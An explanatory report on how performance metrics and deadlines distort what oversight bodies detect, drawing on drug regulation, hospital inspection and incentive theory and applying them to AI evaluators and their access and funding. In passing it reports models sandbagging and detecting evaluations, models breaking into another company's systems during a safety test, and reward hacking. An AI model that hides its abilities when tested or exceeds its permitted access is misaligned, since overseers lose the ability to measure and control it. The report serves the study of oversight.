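# How overseers' own performance metrics shape which AI risks get caught

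## Who checks AI systems, and what the checkers are judged by

An oversight body is a person, team or organisation whose job is to find and report dangers in someone else's work, and it usually has to report figures on its own performance to its superiors. In 2010 and 2011, England's Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, had to register thousands of providers under a new law by fixed dates. It moved inspectors onto processing the applications, and the number of inspections fell sharply during that time.

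An overseer metric is a number that others use to judge, fund or pay an oversight body, or to promote its staff. The commission's count of completed inspections is one example. A hospital's infection rate is usually not an overseer metric, because inspectors use it to judge the hospital. This report is about overseer metrics and the dangers that go unexamined because of them.

Sometimes the same number measures both the organization being checked and the performance of its checkers. For example, a hospital's quality committee looks for infections and errors on the wards, and the directors may judge the committee by the hospital's infection rate. A committee that searches harder and records more infections then appears to be failing.

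### The overseers of AI in late 2026

Most checking of AI happens inside the companies that build it. A company's evaluation team tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its users. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes a typical process in which internal staff first assess what the model can do and then assess the safeguards around it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three models in a new family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, found that none reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and fitted the safeguards to those classifications.

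The company pays these testers, and they have only the power that management gives them. Companies do sometimes pause work voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI was keeping its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold while smaller runs continued. Fortune (2026) noted the same month that most safety expertise on frontier models, the most capable ones, is inside the companies, and argued that the proposed FRONTIER Act would help build a profession of independent verifiers.

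Red-teamers attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. With a language model, the attack is often a prompt designed to get past the model's refusals. Red-teamers may be employees, contractors or outsiders competing for bounties, and the owner pays all of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates this work, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from expert probing. In the expert probing it describes, a panel of specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a model trained to refuse nothing and scored how useful its guidance was. A red-teamer's report can get a flaw fixed, but it delays a launch only if someone in the company decides it should.

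Third-party evaluators work outside an AI company and test its models or review its safety claims. One of the most prominent is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. These evaluators have long had only brief access to models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers were getting days with a model before its release, down from weeks, and that they often shared a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits.

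That began to change in September 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a safety test, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive such access at Anthropic. It also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

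Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which are meant to catch deception and similar behaviour.

Critics thought these arrangements let assessors see much less than an employee can. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive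 conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Third-party evaluation is funded in several ways. Donors fund METR, which takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors cash or credits for using its models. Some decline, and the company says payment never depends on results. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. That seems to conflict with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions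 for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, which asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

Funding from donations does not guarantee independence either. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the evaluators grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic AI risk, and that the same people recur across evaluators, charities and AI companies. The overlap in personnel is easy to show, but a list of past employers cannot establish whether it changes what evaluators find.

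Third-party evaluators can inform a company's decision about whether to release a model, and can publish within limits, but the company still makes the decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found in January that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that drew on private information. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR had somewhat more freedom in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and could tell readers where redactions mattered. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding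 evaluators may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

Some governments run publicly funded evaluators. Britain has the AI Security Institute and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and OpenAI works with both. Their access depends largely on the companies' agreement, though a government's request can influence what a company does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began that release with a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, may call on a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, with fines for refusal. Public and private overseers also have financial ties, as the British institute helps fund METR, which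 has a small contract to advise the AI Office.

Safety boards are committees, trusts or councils with authority to review or stop an AI company's decisions on safety grounds. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a launch. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts indirectly, by electing members of the company's board. The company usually pays for these bodies. They formally have more power than any evaluator, but they run no tests and depend on the information others choose to give them. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks companies to let embedded evaluators speak to boards promptly and without a filter.

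### Why prevention is hard to count

Anyone judging an overseer would most like to know its detection rate, the share of the problems actually present that it finds. If an inspector finds *F* problems and misses *M*, then

detection rate = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The inspector's files can show the number of faults found (*F*) but not the number missed (*M*), because any fault the inspector wrote down would count as found. A report of twelve faults would look the same whether the system had 15 faults, a detection rate of 80%, or 120, a rate of 10%. Changes from one year to the next are also ambiguous, because a fall in reported faults may mean a safer system or a less thorough search.

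Missed problems come to light when they hurt someone, but where disasters are rare, this is a slow and coarse signal. Suppose a type of disaster has a 5% chance of happening in any year when nobody guards against it. Even with no overseer, the chance of ten years without such a disaster is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A decade without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the overseer was effective. It is also weak evidence that the overseer was idle, because the record looks the same whether the overseer prevented a disaster or there was none to prevent.

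A test of an AI model may also find nothing because the model detected the test and intentionally underperformed or hid its abilities, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios that models were cheating more on evaluations and learning to tell when they were being evaluated. Deep access does not remove the doubt. In the assessment at Anthropic, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also significantly uncertain.

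The Hugging Face break-in shows that people treat a danger differently once it has caused an incident everyone can see. Testers had complained for some time about short deadlines and limited access, but the promise of employee-like access came only after the break-in.

### The measures that stand in for detection

Superiors want a figure by the end of the year, so institutions count activity, such as inspections made, reports filed and cases opened. These counts may track the detection rate fairly well as long as nobody's budget depends on them, since an inspectorate that makes more visits tends to find more problems. But a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for moving it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. An inspectorate whose funding depends on its number of visits can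 raise the total by making short visits to well-run premises, and its detection rate may fall as its figures improve.

AI researchers know this law mainly from its effect on the companies being tested. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training their models on it. The same pressure can act on the people who run the tests, and Brundage and colleagues refer to it when they warn that AI auditing could decline into a checkbox exercise.

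Seven stand-ins are common enough in older institutions to deserve separate treatment, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI.

| Measure | Overseers who face it elsewhere | AI overseers who could face it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Regulators with statutory deadlines | Evaluators working towards a launch date |
| Plan completion | Internal audit departments with an annual plan | Evaluation teams with a fixed list of tests |
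| Case counts | Safety and financial regulators | Government institutes |
| Successful attacks | Security testers who earn bounties | Red-teamers |
| Recorded harm | Hospital quality committees | Company teams that log incidents |
| Approval by the overseen | Auditors whom the client hires | Third-party evaluators who need access |
| Absence of visible failure | Boards of directors | Safety boards |

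The evidence for these pairings in AI is uneven. Testers have described time pressure, and Chan told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Companies openly offer bounties for successful attacks. The other pairings are mostly inferred from how similar bodies behave. Even where the pressure is documented, there is usually no record of how it affects which dangers evaluators miss.

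Evaluators have said little about their own circumstances. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems, issued between 2023 and 2025, on how fully each explained the conditions of the work. Each report received a score from 0 to 2 on each of nine items. The item covering how the evaluators were chosen and paid had the lowest average, 0.15, and 17 of the 20 reports scored zero on it. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. Disclosure has since improved. METR lists its major funders, OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with assessors, and Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. These changes concern dealings between organisations. Companies seldom publish the targets they set for their own evaluation staff, who do most of the testing, or what happens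 to someone who misses them. Claims about how metrics affect these staff therefore rest almost wholly on what has happened in other fields.

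## How a measured task draws effort from an unmeasured one

An evaluation team has time to look for only some of the possible dangers. If managers reward it for finding one kind, it may work harder, but it may also spend less time on the others. Economists' standard model of this choice comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). The paper begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and thought a fixed wage would be better.

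### The multitask model

In the model, a principal wants work done and an agent does it. The principal could be an AI company's management and the agent its evaluation team. The agent puts effort *t*₁ into one task and *t*₂ into another. Both benefit the principal, who can measure only the first, through a score *x* that equals *t*₁ plus some random error. The agent receives

pay = β + α*x*,

where β is a fixed wage and α is the reward for each point of score. Effort has a cost to the agent, such as fatigue. In the simplest version this cost depends only on the total hours, whichever task they go to.

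An extra hour on the measured task then earns α, an extra hour on the unmeasured task earns nothing, and the two are equally tiring. If α is even slightly above zero, the agent gains by moving every hour to the measured task. If α is zero, the agent has no financial reason to prefer either task.

Flat pay is useful only if people will do some work without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people work willingly up to some limit and need incentives only to go beyond it. Within that limit, an agent on flat pay does not mind how to divide the hours between tasks and will follow the principal's wishes.

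Now suppose the job is worthless if the agent neglects the unmeasured task entirely. A reward for the score may get the agent to work more hours, but they all go to the measured task, so the principal gets nothing of value. Under a fixed wage, the agent may work less but splits the hours as the principal asks. The best contract therefore pays nothing for the score, even if the agent is indifferent to financial risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom offered this as a reason homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, since a homeowner can check the date but cannot measure the builder's attention to detail.

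Most tasks are not such perfect substitutes. In a more general version of the model, the best value of α depends on

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes further work on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. When the tasks compete for time, *C*₁₂ is positive, so the best reward shrinks as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable.

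### A team with ten weeks

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A team has 10 weeks to look for two equally harmful kinds of risk. If it spends *t* weeks on one kind, it catches that risk with probability 1 − e^(−0.3*t*). The first week on a risk adds 26 percentage points to the chance of catching it, and the tenth adds less than 2.

If the team spends five weeks on each risk, it catches each one with probability 0.78. If a missed risk counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm from missed risks is about 0.45.

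Now suppose the team's appraisal gives the first kind of risk a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. The team raises its score by moving time to the first risk until a little more time on either would add the same amount:

0.9e^(−0.3*t*) = 0.1e^(−0.3(10 − *t*)).

The solution is to spend about 8.7 weeks on the first risk and 1.3 on the second. The team then catches 93% of the first kind and 33% of the second. Its score rises from 0.78 to 0.87, but the expected missed harm also rises by two thirds, to 0.74. A manager who saw only the score would think the team had improved.

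| Appraisal weights (first / second) | Weeks spent | Share caught | Expected missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 78% / 78% | 0.45 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 5.7 / 4.3 | 82% / 73% | 0.46 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 6.4 / 3.6 | 85% / 66% | 0.49 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 7.3 / 2.7 | 89% / 55% | 0.56 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 8.7 / 1.3 | 93% / 33% | 0.74 |
| 1.0 / 0.0 | 10.0 / 0.0 | 95% / 0% | 1.05 |

Slightly wrong weights do little damage. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 raise the missed harm by only 2%. The increase grows quickly as the weights become more uneven, and once the first weight passes about 0.95, the team's best plan is to ignore the second risk.

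### Evidence from factories and rivers

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 126 workers at five Chinese firms that made electronic devices and clocks. For part of the experiment, the workers could earn an output bonus worth about 40% of their base pay. The firms inspected quality only lightly and could not trace a fault to the person responsible, so the researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit. Under the bonus, output rose by 16% and the defect rate by 72%.

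The effect of the bonus depended on how workers were usually paid. Those on a flat hourly wage raised their output by 29%, and their defect rate nearly doubled. Those already on piece rates raised output by only 4%, with no statistically significant change in defects. They had probably been working close to their limit before the bonus.

Many earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because the workers knew their employers could see the quality of their work. They cite an experiment in which an economics journal paid its referees for prompt reports. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their comments to the authors, who did not know who the referees were, became slightly shorter.

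The clearest case involving overseers is the enforcement of water pollution rules in China. Local officials enforce these rules on factories, and from 2003 the central government linked the officials' promotion to readings from water monitoring stations. A station detects only pollution released upstream of it. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang) compared polluting firms just upstream of the stations with those just downstream, and found that the upstream firms' emissions of a major pollutant were more than 57% lower. Officials treated the upstream firms more strictly only after 2003, and mainly in cities whose leaders had a chance of promotion.

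Unlike the team in the ten-week example, these officials did not make the overall outcome worse. Industrial emissions across China started to fall after 2003, and average water quality improved. The metric led officials to enforce the rules more strictly, but mostly where the stations would measure the result.

We can only infer whether AI evaluation teams behave the same way. Outsiders seldom repeat a company's internal tests, so a team that skimped on unscored work would run little risk of being caught. In that respect, it is more like the factory workers than like referees writing to an editor.

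### Three responses to a metric

An overseer can raise a score in three ways: by shifting effort from unmeasured work to measured work, by choosing easier cases, or by changing what goes into the record. An evaluation team that had to complete a certain number of assessments might spend less time on work that did not count, pick hazards for which good tests already existed, or report one assessment as three. All three would raise the total by the same amount.

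To detect a shift of effort, someone has to examine the unscored work itself, ideally before and after the metric takes effect. He and colleagues could do this because they had emissions data for firms on both sides of each station. They also found that the gap between upstream and downstream firms was especially large at automated stations, where readings are harder to manipulate. This suggests that officials near the older manual stations may have altered some readings instead of cleaning up the water.

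Comparing the cases an overseer took with all those it could have taken can show whether it chose easier ones. A rush of cases just before a reporting deadline, such as the one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission each September, is also a reason to look more closely. A British payment scheme for family doctors, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, allowed a sharper test. From 2004 it tied 20 to 25% of a practice's income to indicators such as the share of heart patients whose blood pressure was under control. Payment rose with that share up to a threshold, then stayed flat. Practices could exclude unsuitable patients, such as the terminally ill, from the calculation.

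Only a practice below the threshold could therefore earn more by excluding more patients. *Doctor Behaviour Under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2007) compared practices above and below the threshold in Scotland. Practices that had been below a threshold in the first year excluded more patients in the second, and may have wrongly excluded about 0.9% of patients. These practices also reported lower rates of the diseases concerned. They may have left known patients off the register or looked less hard for new ones.

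A back-check, or a second record that the overseer does not write, reveals changes to the record. In 2014 the health service stopped paying doctors for some of their indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* covers 2,819 English practices before and after the change. Recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell by 62 percentage points in the first year. Thyroid tests, which enter the patient's file automatically, fell by only 12 points. Much of the first drop was probably in note-taking, but the second suggests that patients also received less care. The comparison is imperfect, because doctors may have found it easier to drop advice than blood tests.

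Published results from an AI evaluation would seldom be enough to tell the three responses apart, because they rarely show how many hours the team spent on each risk or which tests it considered and left out.

### When the argument fails

The argument depends on the tasks competing. If work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the best reward is higher. This is plausibly true of some evaluation work, since a team that learns how to get a model's best performance on hacking tests can use the same methods in its biology tests. In trials that Hong and colleagues review, performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India improved the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones.

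Professional motivation also weakens the effect. Wang and Huang (2026) applied the model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* and proved that, under certain assumptions, an AI agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation does not cover. Their proof is not about the people who test AI systems, but a number in their equations, λ, is a convenient way to express the role of motivation. It measures how far the evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives behaviour. In the ten-week example, a team with λ = 0.5 would act as though the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, midway between the appraisal's 0.9 and 0.1 and the true 0.5 and 0.5. The missed harm would then rise by 9% instead of 67%.

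Britain's doctors had some motivation of this kind. Although they excluded some patients for money, they also treated many others without extra pay. Gravelle and colleagues found that about 91% of practices were above the upper thresholds, and that on average they could have treated 12.4% fewer patients without losing any income. Part of the surplus may have been a safety margin, since a practice could not be sure where it would finish the year.

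The argument also fails when the metric tracks harm well. In the ten-week example, an appraisal that gave both risks their true weight would lead the team to the even split. Metrics usually contain some error, and how much it matters depends on the kind of error. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat a metric as the real goal plus an error, and calculate how much of the goal remains when the metric is very high. If both follow bell curves and the error is independent of the goal, with a quarter of its variance, about four fifths of a very high score reflects the real goal. In another case, the error is occasionally enormous and tends to be largest where real performance is poor, so the highest scores go with almost no real achievement. This suggests that a score with a fixed ceiling and little room for error is safer for judging an overseer than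 a raw count of reported flaws, which a determined person can inflate almost without limit.

### Whether an unmeasured overseer would do less

Defenders of metrics can reply that an overseer whom nobody measures may do less work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for flat pay assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a reward. In the ten-week example, a team with no appraisal that split its time evenly would have to work about 6.6 weeks to catch as much harm as the team with the lopsided score. If flat pay reduced the team's effort by more than about a third, even that badly designed score would be better than none.

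The British scheme gives this reply some support. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 11 studies. Three years after payments ended, recorded quality on the affected indicators was typically 12.8 percentage points below the level projected from earlier trends. Care that the scheme had never rewarded was only 1.9 points below its expected level three years after the scheme began. On these figures, removing rewards did more damage than rewarding only part of the work.

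However, the figures come from doctors' records, and some of the fall was probably in record-keeping. The payments also had little lasting effect, since rewarded care was only 0.7 points above its earlier trend after three years. Among indicators with data on both changes, the loss when payments ended was generally at least as large as the earlier gain. Dropping a metric may therefore not return effort to the level that existed before it.

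People who check AI output may have particularly little incentive to do it carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models workers who can either correct an AI system's answers or submit them unchanged. If the system errs once in 1,000 tasks, careful checking can improve at most one result in 1,000. A worker paid by results would then need a reward for each corrected error of at least 1,000 times the cost of checking one task. Under some payment schemes, the payment needed to keep workers attentive therefore rises quickly as the AI improves. This result is theoretical and concerns workers checking individual answers, so applying it to evaluation teams is an inference.

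Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution is to put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs, with strong rewards for the first and weak ones for the second. An AI company could score one group on standard tests and pay another a fixed salary to look for dangers that no test covers. This doesn't work for tasks that can't be separated, such as doing an inspection quickly and doing it carefully. Another option is to reward care directly, as an experiment in India did by paying pollution auditors for accuracy, but this requires someone to recheck their work.

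## Deadlines: what gets skipped when speed is measured

Superiors can easily check whether a review finished on time, but a hurried review may look careful for years. The best evidence of how deadlines affect oversight comes from American drug regulation, where researchers compared decisions made just before a deadline with decisions made at other times.

### Drug review against the clock

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and companies and patient groups complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, drug companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers in exchange for faster decisions. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) sets out the terms. By 1997 the agency was to act on 90% of ordinary applications within 12 months, and on 90% of priority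 applications, for drugs that promised a real advance, within six. A second law in 1997 cut the ordinary limit to 10 months, in stages. If the agency missed its goals, it could lose the fees.

This target counts all decisions made by the deadline equally and doesn't count late ones, so reviewers have a strong reason to finish reviewing a drug that is about to become late and much less reason to hurry one that is already late. A target for the average review time would spread the pressure more evenly.

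The agency's decisions followed this pattern. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely the agency was to approve a drug that was still waiting. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the approval rate in month six was about eight times the rate in month four. By month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold. For ordinary drugs the surge came in month 12 under the first law and in month 10 under the second, though the fall after month 10 was less clear. The surge moved with the deadline, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused it.

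Whether the rush did harm is more disputed. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

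The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the figures. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official, added that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval near a deadline would be normal, not a sign of haste. The researchers had put only 28% of their drugs in that group, so the two sides evidently counted differently.

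Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) and 5% of 226 others (about 11). With numbers this small, a few disputed warnings can change the size of the effect considerably, but most of the gap remained after the corrections.

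The later study used 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. These are ratios of odds rather than probabilities, so if 5% of other drugs received a warning, about 15% of near-deadline drugs would. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply a plausible range of about 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

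The 2007 analysis found that drugs approved near the deadline fared differently from those approved later and from those approved very early. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because difficult drugs take longer to review, leaving more of them still waiting when the deadline comes. If that were the cause, the drugs approved after the deadline should have had the most trouble. Some other difference between the groups could still explain the result, since nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random.

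Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last stage of a review, when staff settle the wording of the label and may consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, agency staff described a rush to finish labels and too little time to consult advisers. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed earlier. If this explanation is right, the rush may have left useful drugs with poor warnings, without necessarily letting useless drugs through.

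The deadlines also had a large benefit. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The extra staff accounted for some of that drop, but patients received effective drugs more than a year sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Their evidence is against the rush at the end of a review, and a better-designed target might prevent that rush without bringing back reviews of nearly three years.

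### Inspectors moved to paperwork

The FDA's deadline applied to the same reviews whose quality was in question. The Department of Health set deadlines for the Care Quality Commission's registration work, but these harmed a different task, inspection, as in the multitask model. Most registrations needed only a review of documents. The commission learned what was happening to patients through inspections, which had targets but no legal deadline.

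According to the National Audit Office's *The Care Quality Commission* (2011), the commission moved inspectors onto registration because it judged that missing the legal timetable was a greater risk than leaving planned reviews undone. Carpenter and colleagues describe the same calculation at the FDA, where everyone sees a missed deadline at once and the penalty is certain, while the harm from poor decisions is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear.

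Care Quality Commission inspectors made 6,840 site visits between October 2009 and March 2010 and 2,008 in the same months a year later, a fall of about 70% (HuffPost UK, *Care Quality Commission Has 'Distorted' Its Priorities, Says Health Select Committee*). MPs on the Health Select Committee blamed the deadline for registering dentists. They also said the change had increased the risk to patients (UK Parliament, *MPs criticise distortion of priorities at key health care regulator*, 2011).

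The 70% probably overstates the effect of the deadline. The commission expected some fall because it was changing to a new system of reviews and did not plan to review any provider until at least three months after registering it. It was also short of inspectors and needed the department's permission to recruit. The average inspector was responsible for 62 locations, when the commission thought 30 to 40 was right. A fairer measure is the share of planned reviews it completed, since a plan can allow for an expected lull. That share was 47% in the six months to March 2011. The National Audit Office could not say how much of the shortfall came from moving inspectors, because the commission had kept no record of how many it moved or for how long.

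Even with this help, the commission missed most of its registration deadlines. It registered the 380 hospital trusts on time, but 17% of about 12,000 care providers were still waiting at the next deadline, and so were 87% of about 8,400 dentists and private ambulance services at the one after that. The department then agreed to delay the registration of family doctors by a year.

The commission's other performance measures gave little warning. The National Audit Office found that most of them counted activity, a few measured time, and none measured quality or results. They showed managers how far registration had fallen behind, but not what inspectors would have found if they had gone out.

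### Winterbourne View

In May 2011 the BBC broadcast secret film of staff abusing patients at Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol for people with learning disabilities. The evidence that this resulted from the registration deadline is weak, although the last inspection listed by the National Audit Office took place in December 2009 and the drop in inspections came between then and the broadcast.

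Under the commission's normal plan, inspectors would review each provider at least once every two years. The hospital was last inspected in December 2009, so its next review might not have been due until December 2011, seven months after the broadcast. The 2009 visit was part of registration. Two inspections by the commission's predecessor had found breaches of the rules, and the commission then registered the hospital with requirements.

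The clearest failure was the Care Quality Commission's response to a whistleblower. The commission says that the local council told it about the concerns of the whistleblower, a former member of staff, in late November 2010, and that he wrote to it directly on 6 December. It did not contact him because it assumed the council was dealing with the matter. The council's meeting did not take place until February. The commission later accepted that if it had spoken to him, it would have understood how serious the abuse was and inspected quickly.

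Overworked inspectors may be more likely to leave such a message to someone else, so the deadline could have contributed. The National Audit Office did not draw that connection. It treated the case as a failure in handling whistleblowers, and said only that the missed reviews had raised the risk of poor care going undetected. Kennedy's *Lessons for the regulator from their involvement in Winterbourne View* summarises the commission's internal review, which concluded that the incidents the hospital had formally reported would not have changed the commission's judgments. The serious case review, an independent inquiry for the local safeguarding board, criticised the system as a whole more harshly. Local Government Lawyer's *Serious Case Review into Winterbourne View details litany of failings* quotes its finding that "light-touch regulation did not work", and lists signs that the authorities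 could have put together, such as frequent restraint and repeated police visits.

The later inspections are better evidence that visits mattered. Inspectors went to all 23 of the owner's sites and found that nearly half fell short of the required standards and that patients had been ill-treated at four of them. The company was already in disgrace, so its sites are weak evidence about the average care home. Inspectors found serious concerns but no abuse on the same scale in a further 150 unannounced inspections, according to the Care Quality Commission's *CQC publishes report of investigation into concerns raised by Winterbourne View* (2012).

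### Sixty days to explain an accident

Hospitals also oversee themselves when they investigate serious incidents, such as an avoidable death. NHS England's *Serious Incident Framework* (2015) gave them 60 working days to finish an investigation, whatever had gone wrong. The limit was meant to help families, who had often waited a long time for answers. But critics argued that a single limit suited neither simple cases nor complicated ones, and that managers paid more attention to whether a report was on time than to whether it explained the incident.

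In 2022 NHS England replaced the 60-working-day rule with its *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*. Hospitals now have more freedom to choose which incidents to investigate in depth, and they agree a timeframe with patients and families where possible. An investigation should normally take one to three months, and never more than six. The usual length has hardly changed, since 60 working days is 12 weeks. But an investigator with a hard case can now take longer without missing a target, and the family still has a limit to rely on.

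### How long AI evaluators get

Evaluation teams at AI companies also work to a deadline, usually a launch date. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) reported that OpenAI squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date, and that staff planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

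In spring 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had less than a week with a forthcoming model. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023. One of them told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can make up for a good deal of lost time, but much less when a team doesn't already know what to look for.

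In 2026, outside testers still reported having days to test. The embedded teams from Apollo Research and Transluce that arrived that autumn have weeks or months. Outsiders could not tell how much time government testing allowed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic both faced a voluntary federal review whose details were not public.

The short windows are documented, but we are inferring that they have the effects seen at the FDA, and also that companies judge evaluation staff by whether they finish on time. A short window can do harm even if staff aren't judged this way, because it gives them fewer hours to work. Judging them on punctuality would also give them a reason not to ask for more time. If the drug evidence carries over, the work most at risk is what comes last, such as following up a strange result, consulting outside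 experts or writing the warnings that users will read.

### Dangers that take time to appear

A company with enough computing power can test many copies of a model at once, so it might seem that a short window hardly matters. For some dangers that is true. Suppose an AI agent does something harmful on average once in every 1,000 days of operation. If *n* copies run for *T* days, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

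1 − e^(−*nT*/1000).

Ten copies running for five days would reveal the problem only 5% of the time, but a thousand copies would reveal it 99% of the time. If the same failure began only after an agent had worked on one task for 20 days, a five-day test would miss it no matter how many copies ran. The failure might take that long to appear because the agent must first build up a long record of its own notes and decisions.

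| Copies | Days | Chance of seeing a failure that can occur at any time | Chance of seeing a failure that begins after day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% | 0% |
| 10 | 60 | 45% | 33% |

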